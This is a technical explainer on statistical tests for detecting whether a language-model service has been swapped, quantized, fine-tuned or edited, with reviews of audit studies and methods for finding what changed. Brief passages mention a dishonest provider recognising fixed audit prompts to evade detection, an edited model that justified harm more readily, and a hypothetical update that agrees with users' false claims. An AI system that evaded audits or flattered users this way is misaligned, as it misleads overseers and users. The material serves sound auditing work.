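Real shifts rarely consist of one clean change in an average or a correlation. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, designed a way to compare tests over many kinds of shift. They start with a reference distribution and deform it by an amount ε, then enlarge ε until the test detects the change. The smaller the value of ε at that point, the more sensitive the test. They wanted simple, interpretable benchmarks against which to judge learned tests, so all five tests in the study are hand-chosen:

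- The mean Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions for each variable, and averages these gaps.
- The sliced KS test does the same along randomly chosen directions, each of which combines all the variables into one number.
- The sliced Wasserstein test also uses random directions. Along each one it sorts both samples, pairs the values in order and averages the distances between the pairs.
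- The Fréchet Gaussian distance compares the averages and covariances of the two samples.
- The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test uses a polynomial kernel of degree four.

The random directions help detect shifts in correlation. In the example of length and formality, the sum of the two scores has a variance of 2 in the baseline and 3 in the monitored system, so a test along that direction can detect the change.

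The artificial data consisted of correlated normal distributions and mixtures of normal distributions, with 5, 20 or 100 variables. The study also used simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. One version described each jet by three overall measurements and another by 90 measurements of its individual particles. Grossi and colleagues found that the three tests based on one-dimensional comparisons were generally about as sensitive as the other two and much faster.

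### Adding a learned test

*Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025) later added a learned test to the same comparison. The test is a version of the New Physics Learning Machine that replaces the neural network with a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, which is faster to train. Like the original, it calculates its statistic on the training data, and the analyst chooses its settings using only reference data.

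The two samples in each comparison were equal in size, with between 10,000 and 100,000 observations each. Each test's threshold was set by comparing pairs of unshifted samples, 10,000 times for the artificial data and 1,000 times for the jets. The next step was to find the deformation at which the test's average statistic over 100 repetitions reached the threshold, so a test detects a deformation of this size in roughly half of all attempts.

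There were seven deformations: shifting the averages, widening the distributions, weakening the correlations, raising the values to a power slightly above or slightly below 1, and adding normal or uniform noise. The table gives a selection of the smallest detectable deformations at a 5% false-alarm rate. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Data and deformation | Mean KS | Sliced Wasserstein | Fréchet Gaussian | MMD | Learned test |
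|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 20 variables: averages shifted | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| Normal, 20 variables: correlations weakened | not detected | 0.044 | 0.0075 | 0.052 | 0.0027 |
| Mixture, 20 variables: averages shifted | 0.0048 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.044 | 0.0025 |
| Mixture, 20 variables: normal noise added | 0.0075 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.037 |
| Jets, 3 variables: normal noise added | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.095 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
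| Particles, 90 variables: correlations weakened | not detected | 0.052 | 0.0040 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Particles, 90 variables: power below 1 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Particles, 90 variables: normal noise added | 0.095 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The learned test was the most sensitive to all seven deformations of the three-variable jets and of the correlated normal distribution with 20 variables. Its lead was largest when the averages of the jets shifted, where it could detect a shift about 370 times smaller than the next best test could. It also did well at detecting weakened correlations, which the researchers produced by shuffling values within each variable. Shuffling leaves each variable's own distribution unchanged, as in the example of length and formality, so the mean KS test could not detect the change even when the correlations were entirely destroyed.

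Even where the learned test ranked first, it was far from optimal. For the artificial distributions, Grossi and colleagues could often calculate the likelihood ratio exactly, which gives the best possible test when the analyst knows precisely which deformation to look for. When the averages of the normal distribution shifted, that test detected a deformation of 0.011, a fifth of the size the learned test needed.

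Grossi and colleagues conclude that the learned test consistently ranks best or second best, with no specific failure cases. Their own results for the 90 particle measurements contradict this. The learned test ranked first for only two of the seven deformations, and last when the researchers raised the values to a power slightly below 1. The mean KS test could detect a deformation less than a third as large in that case, a difference well outside the range of uncertainty. The mean KS test was also about five times more sensitive than the learned test when noise blurred the 20-variable mixture. Grossi and colleagues don't explain this result. One plausible reason is that each variable in the mixture has sharp peaks, which a little noise visibly blurs, and the learned test used a kernel too wide to represent such fine detail.

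More generally, Grossi and colleagues report that the learned test is strongest with up to about 20 variables and improves as the samples grow. They attribute its weaker results in higher dimensions to the kernel method, which works less well when observations are far apart, and suggest that features from a pretrained network might help. The rows on correlations fit this explanation. With 20 variables, the smallest weakening the learned test could detect was about a third as large as the smallest the Fréchet Gaussian distance could detect, but with 90 it was more than four times as large. The Fréchet Gaussian distance compares covariances directly, so it doesn't have to learn from limited data which property changed.

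### Conditions that favour each kind of test

Kim and colleagues recommend a hand-chosen test when data is scarce or has little structure and the analyst can say precisely which difference would matter. They recommend a classifier when data is plentiful or highly structured and the difference is hard to specify, as with images of two beetle species. Text from a language model is highly structured, but audits usually have far fewer outputs than the tens of thousands in the experiments by Grossi and colleagues, so a learned test trained from scratch would probably perform worse in an audit than in those experiments.

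Hand-chosen tests have also improved. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, calibrate the sliced Wasserstein test by permutation and prove that the smallest difference it can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. No test can achieve a faster rate for the types of distribution they consider, which include any with a limited number of possible values. The auditor only needs to decide how many random directions to use, without choosing a kernel or training anything. Using more directions increases the test's power but takes longer.

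A guarantee about the rate doesn't ensure good performance at a particular sample size. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that random directions work badly when two distributions differ along only a few directions in a space of many dimensions. Suppose all 1,000 numbers in an embedding are independent with variance 1, and an update shifts one of them by one standard deviation. A typical random direction is almost at right angles to that number's axis, so the shift along it is only about 1/√1000, or 0.03 standard deviations. A classifier can concentrate on the number that changed if it has enough training data to find it. It can't concentrate on a few numbers when an update moves all 1,000 slightly.

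A good representation can reverse these results. An auditor who has chosen a few features that respond to the shifts of interest can compare them directly, and a classifier trained on the same features also needs less data. The result of a learned test also depends on settings such as the kernel width. Grossi and colleagues found that changing these settings affected both the test's overall sensitivity and which deformations it detected best.

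Computing time can also determine which test to use. With 20 normal variables and 20,000 observations in each sample, one run of the learned test took 4.4 seconds, against 0.011 seconds for the mean KS test. Finding the threshold from 10,000 pairs of samples took about 12 hours for the learned test and under two minutes for the mean KS test, and choosing the learned test's settings beforehand required more runs. For the jets, the learned test was only about 17 times slower than the fastest alternative. A delay of hours is acceptable before a major release, but not for a check after every small update, unless the baseline, sample size and settings are unchanged and the auditor can reuse an earlier threshold.

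An auditor can run both a test on the averages and a classifier test on the same outputs. Running each at the 2.5% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This stricter level raises the amount of data either test needs to detect a faint shift on its own with 80% power by about 27%. In the example of answer lengths, the test on the averages would need about 3,100 outputs instead of 2,500. The classifier test adds some chance of detecting a change in correlation, which the test on the averages would never detect.

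## Detecting altered language models from their text

Researchers can test these methods on language models by altering a model themselves, so they know in advance that a shift exists. In these experiments, the size of the alteration matters more than the choice of classifier. A classifier can recognise another company's model from almost any answer, but none of the classifiers described below reliably detected from ordinary answers that a model stored its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16.

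### Different models and different sizes

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to several models and collected 11,000 answers from each. They fine-tuned LLM2vec, a language model adapted to produce embeddings, to identify which model had written an answer without seeing the prompt. They trained it on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It identified which of five commercial models had written an answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 90% for all but one of the 22 pairs of models from different companies. The exception was 81.7%, for the versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

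The table orders some of their two-way comparisons by difficulty. The last column gives the number of held-out answers a classifier with this accuracy would need for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| What differed | Accuracy | Held-out answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.3% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and with 72 billion parameters | 85.5% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and with 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 90 |
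| One model, always the most probable token or random draws | 59.6% | 170 |
| One model, always the most probable token or draws from the likeliest few | 52.9% | 1,800 |

Sun and colleagues describe the accuracies in the last two rows as only marginally better than chance, which is fair if the aim is to sort individual answers. But if these comparisons also used 1,000 validation answers per setting, even 52.9% accuracy has a p-value of about 0.005, so the classifier did detect the change of settings.

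Much of the signal is superficial. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced accuracy, and the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy among the commercial models. ChatGPT, for example, often begins with "Certainly!" The signal is also robust. Accuracy among four smaller open models fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the models were told not to use lists or bold type, and it stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the answers. A classifier trained on one collection of prompts was right at least 88% of the time on three others.

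Training a classifier therefore works well when an auditor suspects that a provider has substituted a different model, but it is hardly necessary. Gao and colleagues' test, described below, needs no training and detected every swap between model families with 250 answers from each system.

### Models trained on the same data

Models from different companies differ partly because they were trained on different texts. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, removed that difference by training small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. The models then wrote continuations from the opening characters of up to a million web pages, and two classifiers were trained to identify which of three models had written each text, a task where random guessing is right 33.3% of the time. One classifier used only how often each token appeared,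 and the other was a neural network that took the whole text as input.

| What differed among the three models | Word counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (0.5, 1 and 3 billion) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (the size of each training step) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the data) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |
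| Order of the data during later fine-tuning only | 39.9% | 40.3% |

The test sets contained 10,000 texts, so chance alone would move these figures by about half a percentage point, and every row shows a clear detection. At 40% accuracy, about 300 held-out texts would be enough to show that the three models are not identical.

Training the classifier is the most demanding step. Suzuki and colleagues used a million texts from each model. In a separate comparison of six public models, accuracy rose steadily as they increased the training set from 1,000 texts per model to a million. Sun and colleagues found that 10,000 were enough, but their models were easier to tell apart. So 10,000 answers may be enough for an auditor to recognise a different product, but far too few to recognise a retrained copy of the same one.

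Suzuki and colleagues also found that models trained on the same data grew more alike with longer training, up to a trillion tokens. Commercial models usually train on much more than that, so two runs of the same recipe may differ less than those in the table.

These differences may not matter in practice. The three models with different seeds scored 52.2%, 51.4% and 52.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A company that retrains a model in exactly the same way should still expect a sufficiently powerful test to raise an alarm, unless it sets a tolerance for small differences. When only the seed differed, the neural network was barely more accurate than the word-count classifier, so an auditor could start with the word-count classifier, which takes less compute.

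### Models stored at lower precision

Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Asking the model whether it has been quantized is the simplest test, but it doesn't work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave their correct size or precision less than 5% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tried classifiers like those of Sun and colleagues on four models, comparing each with two 8-bit versions of itself. They collected 10,000 training answers and 1,000 validation answers from every version and trained four classifiers on each of the eight pairs. The 32 accuracies ranged from 48.70% to 51.65%. They call this strong evidence that text classifiers are ineffective for identifying quantized models.

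With 2,000 validation answers, a classifier must reach 51.8% accuracy to show a difference at the 5% level, and none did. According to the power formula for accuracy tests, a classifier with a true accuracy of 53% would reach that threshold 85% of the time, one with 52% would reach it 56% of the time, and one with 51% would reach it 23% of the time. A single failure therefore rules out an easily detectable difference but is weak evidence against a true accuracy of 51% or 52%.

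The 32 results together are more informative, and they average 50.15%. The four classifiers for each pair were tested on the same answers, so it is safest to count them as one result, which leaves eight results and a standard error of 0.4 points. The average true accuracy is probably below 50.8%, although it could be higher for one pair. At 50.8%, an auditor would need about 24,000 held-out answers for 80% power, in addition to the 20,000 used for training, so a classifier of this kind is a poor way to look for 8-bit storage.

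Despite this failure, 8-bit models may still write different text from the originals. Kübler and colleagues found that 8-bit storage changed many individual scores without changing overall accuracy. But a classifier can recognise answers to new prompts only if the difference recurs from prompt to prompt, and changes like these may not.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, looked for subtler traces by having language models read the text. They used four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They fed the answers of all three versions to the 16-bit model and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to identify which version wrote each answer. Accuracy was just under 40%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that the text "lacks distinguishing signals".

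Their figures contradict this. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier correctly labelled 36.7% of the 16-bit answers, 29.8% of the 8-bit answers and 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, an average of 38.0%. The test set contained 1,350 answers, and random guessing would score this high in about one of every 8,000 such tests. The classifier is too inaccurate to judge a single answer, but it did detect a difference between the versions, almost all of it in the 4-bit version.

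They also fine-tuned the 16-bit models themselves to recognise the precision behind a text. The training included three tasks:

- Given one answer, name its precision. Accuracy was 35% to 39%, where guessing gives 33%.
- Given two answers to the same question, pick the one with a stated precision. Accuracy was 58% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%.
- Given the answers of all three versions to the same question, pick the one with a stated precision. Accuracy was 61% to 63%, where guessing gives 33%.

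In the third task, the models identified the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but were right about the other two less than half the time. Comparing answers probably helps because the question affects an answer far more than the precision does, and two answers to the same question share that influence. At 60% accuracy, a test would need only about 150 pairs. An auditor who can still query the baseline should therefore train the classifier on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

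Izawa and colleagues generated the texts at temperature zero and discarded every question on which all three versions gave the same answer. In principle, anyone with the 16-bit model could have identified its answers by running it again and looking for an exact match. The fine-tuned models started from the same 16-bit weights but still confused the 16-bit model's answers with the 8-bit ones. Where the two models' answers differed, training had found no pattern in the differences that carried over to new questions.

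Checking whether a service's answers exactly match those of a reference copy isn't a practical audit. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token, and the answers never matched exactly.

### Repeated answers to the same prompts

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, avoids the need for a pattern that carries over. The auditor chooses a small set of prompts, collects several answers to each from both systems, and compares only answers to the same prompt. The statistic is a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

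k(y, y′) = number of positions i with yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

"The bank opened in London" and "The bank opened in Paris" match at four word positions. "The British bank opened in London" matches the first sentence at only one, because "British" moves every later word along by one position.

A short calculation shows what this kernel measures. Let Pᵢ(v) be the probability that the baseline's answer to a given prompt has token v at position i, and Qᵢ(v) the same probability for the monitored system. Two independent baseline answers match at position i with probability Σᵥ Pᵢ(v)², and a baseline answer matches a monitored one with probability Σᵥ Pᵢ(v)Qᵢ(v). Substituting these into the definition of MMD gives

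MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))².

For each prompt, the test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position. It then averages the result over the prompts.

Suppose the baseline begins its answer to prompt A with "The" 60% of the time and "It" 40% of the time, and does the reverse for prompt B. A quantized version swaps the two frequencies on both prompts. Overall, each system begins half of its answers with "The", so a classifier given only the first word, without the prompt, can't tell them apart. The Hamming kernel compares the systems on each prompt, where the frequency of each word differs by 0.2. It squares these differences, which makes them all positive, so opposite changes add up instead of cancelling.

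The kernel can't detect a change in which tokens occur together if each token's frequency at each position stays the same. Suppose a baseline answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while the monitored system answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Every token has the same frequency at every position in both systems, so the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel may fail to separate some distributions, but they chose it because kernels that can separate all distributions tend to need more data. One such kernel counts only exact repeats of whole answers, which may never occur in a small sample.

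The main experiment used 25 prompts, each a passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages for the model to continue, with answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Five models were tested against altered versions of themselves. Three alterations changed the number format from 32 bits to 16, 8 or 4. The fourth added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each system, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations at a 5% false-alarm rate.

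The test was much less powerful against 16-bit storage than against the other three alterations, a difference the median doesn't show. Few auditors would mind, since 16 bits is a normal format for running these models, and Gao and colleagues treat it as acceptable in their audit of commercial services.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or programming. After 42 training steps, the test already detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning had used only programming and the test used only Wikipedia prompts. An auditor may therefore be able to detect an alteration without using prompts on its subject.

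This experiment and the classifier experiment of Cai and colleagues differ in too many ways to show that kernels beat classifiers:

| | Model Equality Testing | Classifiers on 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25, with about ten answers each | Thousands of conversational requests |
| Answers from each system | 250 | 11,000 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.6 |
| What the method compares | Answers to the same prompt | Answers without their prompts |
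| Alterations | 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit storage, watermark | 8-bit storage only |

A fair comparison would give a classifier the same 25 prompts, with ten answers to each, and include the prompt as an input. The classifier could then learn what changed on each prompt, including changes in how tokens combine. But only half of the answers could be used for training, and five per prompt is very little to learn from. The kernel needs no training, so it can use all 250 answers. A classifier becomes more attractive when the auditor can collect hundreds of answers to each prompt.

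Cai and colleagues also tried the kernel test, again with 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50 tokens and temperature 1. On the smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit storage was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, the false-alarm rate. The headline figure of 77.4% is far higher, but it is a median over several alterations and an average over five models, two of which have 70 billion parameters. The test may always have been weak on small models in 8-bit form.

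One result from Gao and colleagues supports this explanation. When they compared characters instead of tokens, the test's power was 7% against 8-bit storage of Llama 3.1 8B, 32% against a watermark, and still 100% against 4-bit storage. Comparing characters makes the test less powerful partly because a single longer word shifts every later character. However, Cai and colleagues describe comparing tokens, so the two sets of results don't fully agree.

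On the larger models, the test worked until Cai and colleagues mixed the two versions. When only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit model, power fell to about 5%. This is because replacing a fifth of the answers reduces every difference in frequency to a fifth of its size, and MMD², which is a squared distance, to a twenty-fifth. The test then needs about 25 times as many answers, or roughly 6,250 from each system instead of 250. An accuracy test needs 25 times as many held-out answers for the same reason, so training a classifier doesn't avoid the problem. A routing fault that affects a small share of requests, like the one in August 2025, produces this kind of mixture.

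### An audit of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with their own 32-bit and 16-bit copies of the model and counted a difference only if the test distinguished the endpoint from both. They used the Wikipedia prompts for every endpoint, and added programming problems and general instructions for the 8-billion-parameter models. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents.

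The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Three of the 11 passed on the Wikipedia prompts and failed only on the programming problems or instructions, so the result depended on the choice of prompts. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

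Random false alarms can't explain these results, because Gao and colleagues tested at the 1% level or below, repeated every test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half of them. The cause is still unclear. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference, possibly because the service used a different model, returned stored answers or ignored the temperature setting. As with the harmless configuration differences discussed earlier, the test can't show which of these explanations is correct.

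The results for the 20 endpoints that passed are harder to interpret. Most services return text rather than tokens, so the audit had to compare characters, which is a weaker test. The rule about repeated samples reduces power further, because an alteration that the test detects in 40% of samples gets flagged only about 37% of the time. All four of Together.ai's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. A pass therefore makes a different model family or 4-bit storage unlikely, but not 8-bit storage. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

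A fixed set of prompts also makes an audit easy to recognise. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could detect known test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Sending each of 25 prompts ten times makes the audit even easier to detect. The auditor can choose new prompts for every audit only while the baseline is available to answer them. An auditor with only stored reference answers must keep using the old prompts.

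### Simpler features and richer access

An auditor can detect some alterations without a kernel or a classifier because they change an obvious property of the text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five older OpenAI models. They measured about a dozen features of each text, such as length, sentiment and vocabulary variety. They then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare each feature's cumulative distribution in two samples.

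They then mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and tried to detect small changes in the proportions. Word count did best. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it detected a change of three percentage points in 97% of comparisons, and with 22,000 it detected a change of two points in 84%. Combining all the features, with a correction for multiple tests, did almost as well. It reliably detected a change of four points with the smaller samples and three points with the larger ones. A test on sentence embeddings compressed to a single number was much weaker, detecting a ten-point change only half the time with 11,000 texts in each sample.

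Word count succeeded because the replacement model's texts were more than two and a half times as long. Most updates won't be so obvious. The reported rates also appear to understate sampling noise, because the two samples in each comparison seem to have shared most of their texts. When Dima and colleagues compared samples of 22,000 that differed by one percentage point, the KS gap in one feature was only 0.003, whereas independent samples of that size typically differ by about 0.008 by chance. An auditor who compares fresh answers from two different weeks would face this extra noise and detect a change near the detection limit not much more than half the time.

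The KS test could not have revealed a one-point change with any feature. With 22,000 texts in each sample, it requires a gap of about 1.3 percentage points between the samples' cumulative distributions for significance at the 5% level, and replacing 1% of the texts can shift a cumulative distribution by at most one point.

A feature can also move in an unexpected direction. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then repeated this with an added instruction to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The individual reviews looked normal, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. When the statement said "brightest and happiest" instead, average sentiment also fell, to 0.48. A test only for more cheerful reviews would have missed this drop, but the KS test on the whole distribution easily detected both changes.

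Access to token probabilities helps far more than any feature of the text. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes by tracking log-probabilities, using 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens per test. Collecting 250 answers of 50 tokens each takes about 12,500 output tokens from the monitored system. The log-probability statistic is a fixed average, so where a service returns these probabilities, training a text classifier to find out whether anything has changed is a waste of money.

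A model's internal activations provide even more information than its text, but normally only the company that runs the model can read them. Izawa and colleagues gave identical prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model and trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell the versions apart. Using activations at the last token of the prompt, the classifier was close to 100% accurate from the first quantized layer through the middle layers, and it stayed above 80% in the final third. They then trained a small set of additional weights that let a model state its own precision, and the model was always right when it was quantized with the method used in training.

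The detector failed on other quantization methods. It labelled every 8-bit model produced by two unfamiliar methods as 16-bit, and its accuracy fell sharply even when the only change was how the familiar method grouped the weights. Adding a second method to the training data didn't solve the problem. IRIS lost little power on a substitute model that was absent from its training data, but these results show that such transfer can't be assumed. Someone who trains a detector on simulated quantization should test it on methods left out of the training data before relying on a negative result.

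## Finding out what changed

A significant test result means the two samples probably came from different distributions. It doesn't identify the difference, which may be as harmless as a new style of quotation marks or as serious as wrong medical advice. An auditor has to work out what changed and by how much before acting on an alarm.

### Reading the classifier's scores

The auditor can start with the classifier that raised the alarm, sorting the held-out outputs by its scores and reading perhaps the 20 highest, which look most typical of the monitored system, and the 20 lowest. Training outputs are less useful, since some get extreme scores only because the classifier memorised them. If a system has begun to recommend a product in 2% of its answers, 1,000 monitored outputs contain about 20 recommendations. A good classifier would put these at the top of the list, where the auditor would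 easily notice them.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab examined their classifier's scores and found that computer-generated images it confidently labelled as fake looked worse than those it hesitantly labelled as real. They also inspected the features the classifier relied on. For research papers, the strongest features for learning theory corresponded to words such as "norm" and "hilbert". For faces, the strongest features were around the eyebrows, smile lines and lips. An auditor of text can train a simple classifier on word counts and read the weight it gives each word.

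Scores and weights show what the classifier used, which may not be the change that matters. Suppose an update makes a system open 60% of its answers with "Great question!" and agree with a user's false claim in 2% of them, while the baseline does neither. A classifier that relies only on the opening phrase is right 80% of the time. The 20 highest-scoring answers will probably all contain the phrase. If the two changes occur independently, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 agrees with a false claim, in which case the auditor will conclude that only the tone has changed. If they occur together, a developer might delete the phrase, and the classifier would then stop flagging the system even though it still agreed with false claims.

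To guard against this, the auditor can remove the suspected cue from both samples, retrain the classifier and test again. A new alarm shows that something else differs, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that nothing else does. In this example, false agreement in 2% of answers would be as hard for an accuracy test to detect as the product recommendations were.

### Testing descriptions in words

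An impression from reading 40 outputs may not hold for the rest. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model write down such impressions and then test them on new outputs. Their method compares a baseline model with a modified version:

1. Group prompts on related subjects into contexts, and collect answers from both models to the same prompts.
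2. In each context, set aside some prompts, with all their answers, for testing.
3. Show a language model, GPT-5, 20 of the remaining answers from each model. It describes how they differ in up to 100 words, with instructions to focus on content more than style.
4. Give a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the description and one held-out prompt and answer at a time, without revealing which model wrote the answer. It returns a number from 0 to 100 for how well the text fits the description of the baseline.
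5. Test whether the baseline's answers get higher numbers than the modified model's, and correct for the number of descriptions tested.
6. Have GPT-5 summarise the descriptions that pass.

The description does the job of a trained classifier, since it comes from one part of the data and faces its test on another.

Step 5 uses the Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on the ranking of the numbers. The test pairs every baseline answer with every answer from the modified model and finds the share of pairs where the baseline answer has the higher number, counting ties as half. This share is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. With N held-out answers, half from each model, the AUROC's standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about 1/√(3N). For 200 answers that is 0.041, and a single description passes at the 5% level if its AUROC exceeds 0.567.

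One of the prompt collections had 135 contexts, so it produced 135 descriptions. If the models were identical, about seven would pass at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.037% for each and raises the required AUROC to 0.638. This keeps the probability of accepting any false description below 5%, but it also rejects many true ones.

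Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false descriptions among those that pass. It sorts the p-values of all M descriptions from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which

p_(i) ≤ (i/M) × q,

where q is the permitted share, here 5%. Every description up to that rank passes. Suppose ten descriptions have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and five above 0.2. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four descriptions pass. Bonferroni would pass two, and no correction would pass five. The milder procedure suits an auditor who is collecting leads to follow up. For a public accusation against a provider, Bonferroni is safer.

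### Planted changes and real side effects

To see whether the method identifies known changes, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Taoism. They compared it with the uninstructed model on prompts about the other 35 traits, four times for each trait. Another language model judged whether each description that passed had named the planted trait. At least one description named it in every run, and on average 65% of the contexts produced such a description. The share ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

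Success in every run is weak evidence, because a judge that wrongly accepted 10% of descriptions would find at least one match among 35 in about 97% of runs. The judge disagreed with two human raters on 17% and 23% of a sample of 60. The average of 65% is better evidence. But nearly every context produced a description that passed, so about a third of the passing descriptions did not name the trait. Those descriptions still had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the ones that named it. A description, like a classifier, can therefore score well by capturing something that only accompanies the real change.

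The method was then applied to three real modifications, using three collections of prompts: statements about values and personality, unfinished Wikipedia sentences to complete, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUROC in brackets.

| Modification | Personality statements (135 contexts) | Sentence openings (50) | Misconceptions (15) |
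|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Editing ten facts | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The first modification was to train Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the new model worked through prompts step by step and stayed on topic. It also refused harmful requests more consistently and favoured human oversight, which was less predictable.

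The second changed ten facts by editing the weights of Llama 3 8B. One edit changed a man's last place of residence to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, turned questions into questionnaires and justified harm more readily. When prompted about entertainers, it often described them as political figures. That description had an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out prompts from the same context but only 0.56 on prompts from other contexts, so the change was largely limited to that context. On a conventional test, the model's probability of answering "yes" or "no" to the personality statements changed by only about 0.015 on average.

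The third modification was training Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The modified model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors, including on subjects unrelated to the books. These effects were mild, with AUROCs of at most 0.644.

Pope and colleagues take the zero in the table as evidence that the method doesn't report differences that aren't there. The zero is encouraging, but comparing a model with itself would be a more direct check. The results also depend on which model scores the answers. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions passed per prompt collection when Qwen3 scored the answers, but only 14 and 17 with two other scoring models.

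A description that passes may also combine several differences, and the test doesn't establish that each part is true. An auditor can split it into single claims and test each on fresh outputs, which costs about nine cents per description.

The method is poorly suited to rare behaviour. A behaviour in 2% of answers has a 33% chance of appearing in a sample of 20, and even a perfect description of it would have an AUROC of only 0.51. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a way to generate candidates from more data. A language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and this second method then groups similar differences and condenses each group into one statement. The same behaviour would appear about 20 times in 1,000 answers, but testing the resulting statement would still require a large sample.

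### How large a change is worth acting on

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. An accuracy of 51% gives a p-value of 0.26 on 1,000 held-out outputs and one below a billionth on 100,000, although the systems differ equally in both cases. Rauba and colleagues therefore report an effect size as well. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, collects the similarities between pairs of baseline answers, P₀, and between baseline and monitored answers, P₁. By default, the effect size ω is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two collections,

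ω = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M), with M = ½ (P₀ + P₁),

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average of ln(P/M) over values drawn from P. It is 0 when the collections have the same distribution. The p-value comes from the permutation test described at the start.

One experiment compared answers to a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, the role of doctor gave an ω of 0.22, which was not significant, while the role of comedian gave 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. ω cannot be negative and random variation always pushes it above zero, so an auditor should compare it with its average over the shuffles rather than with zero.

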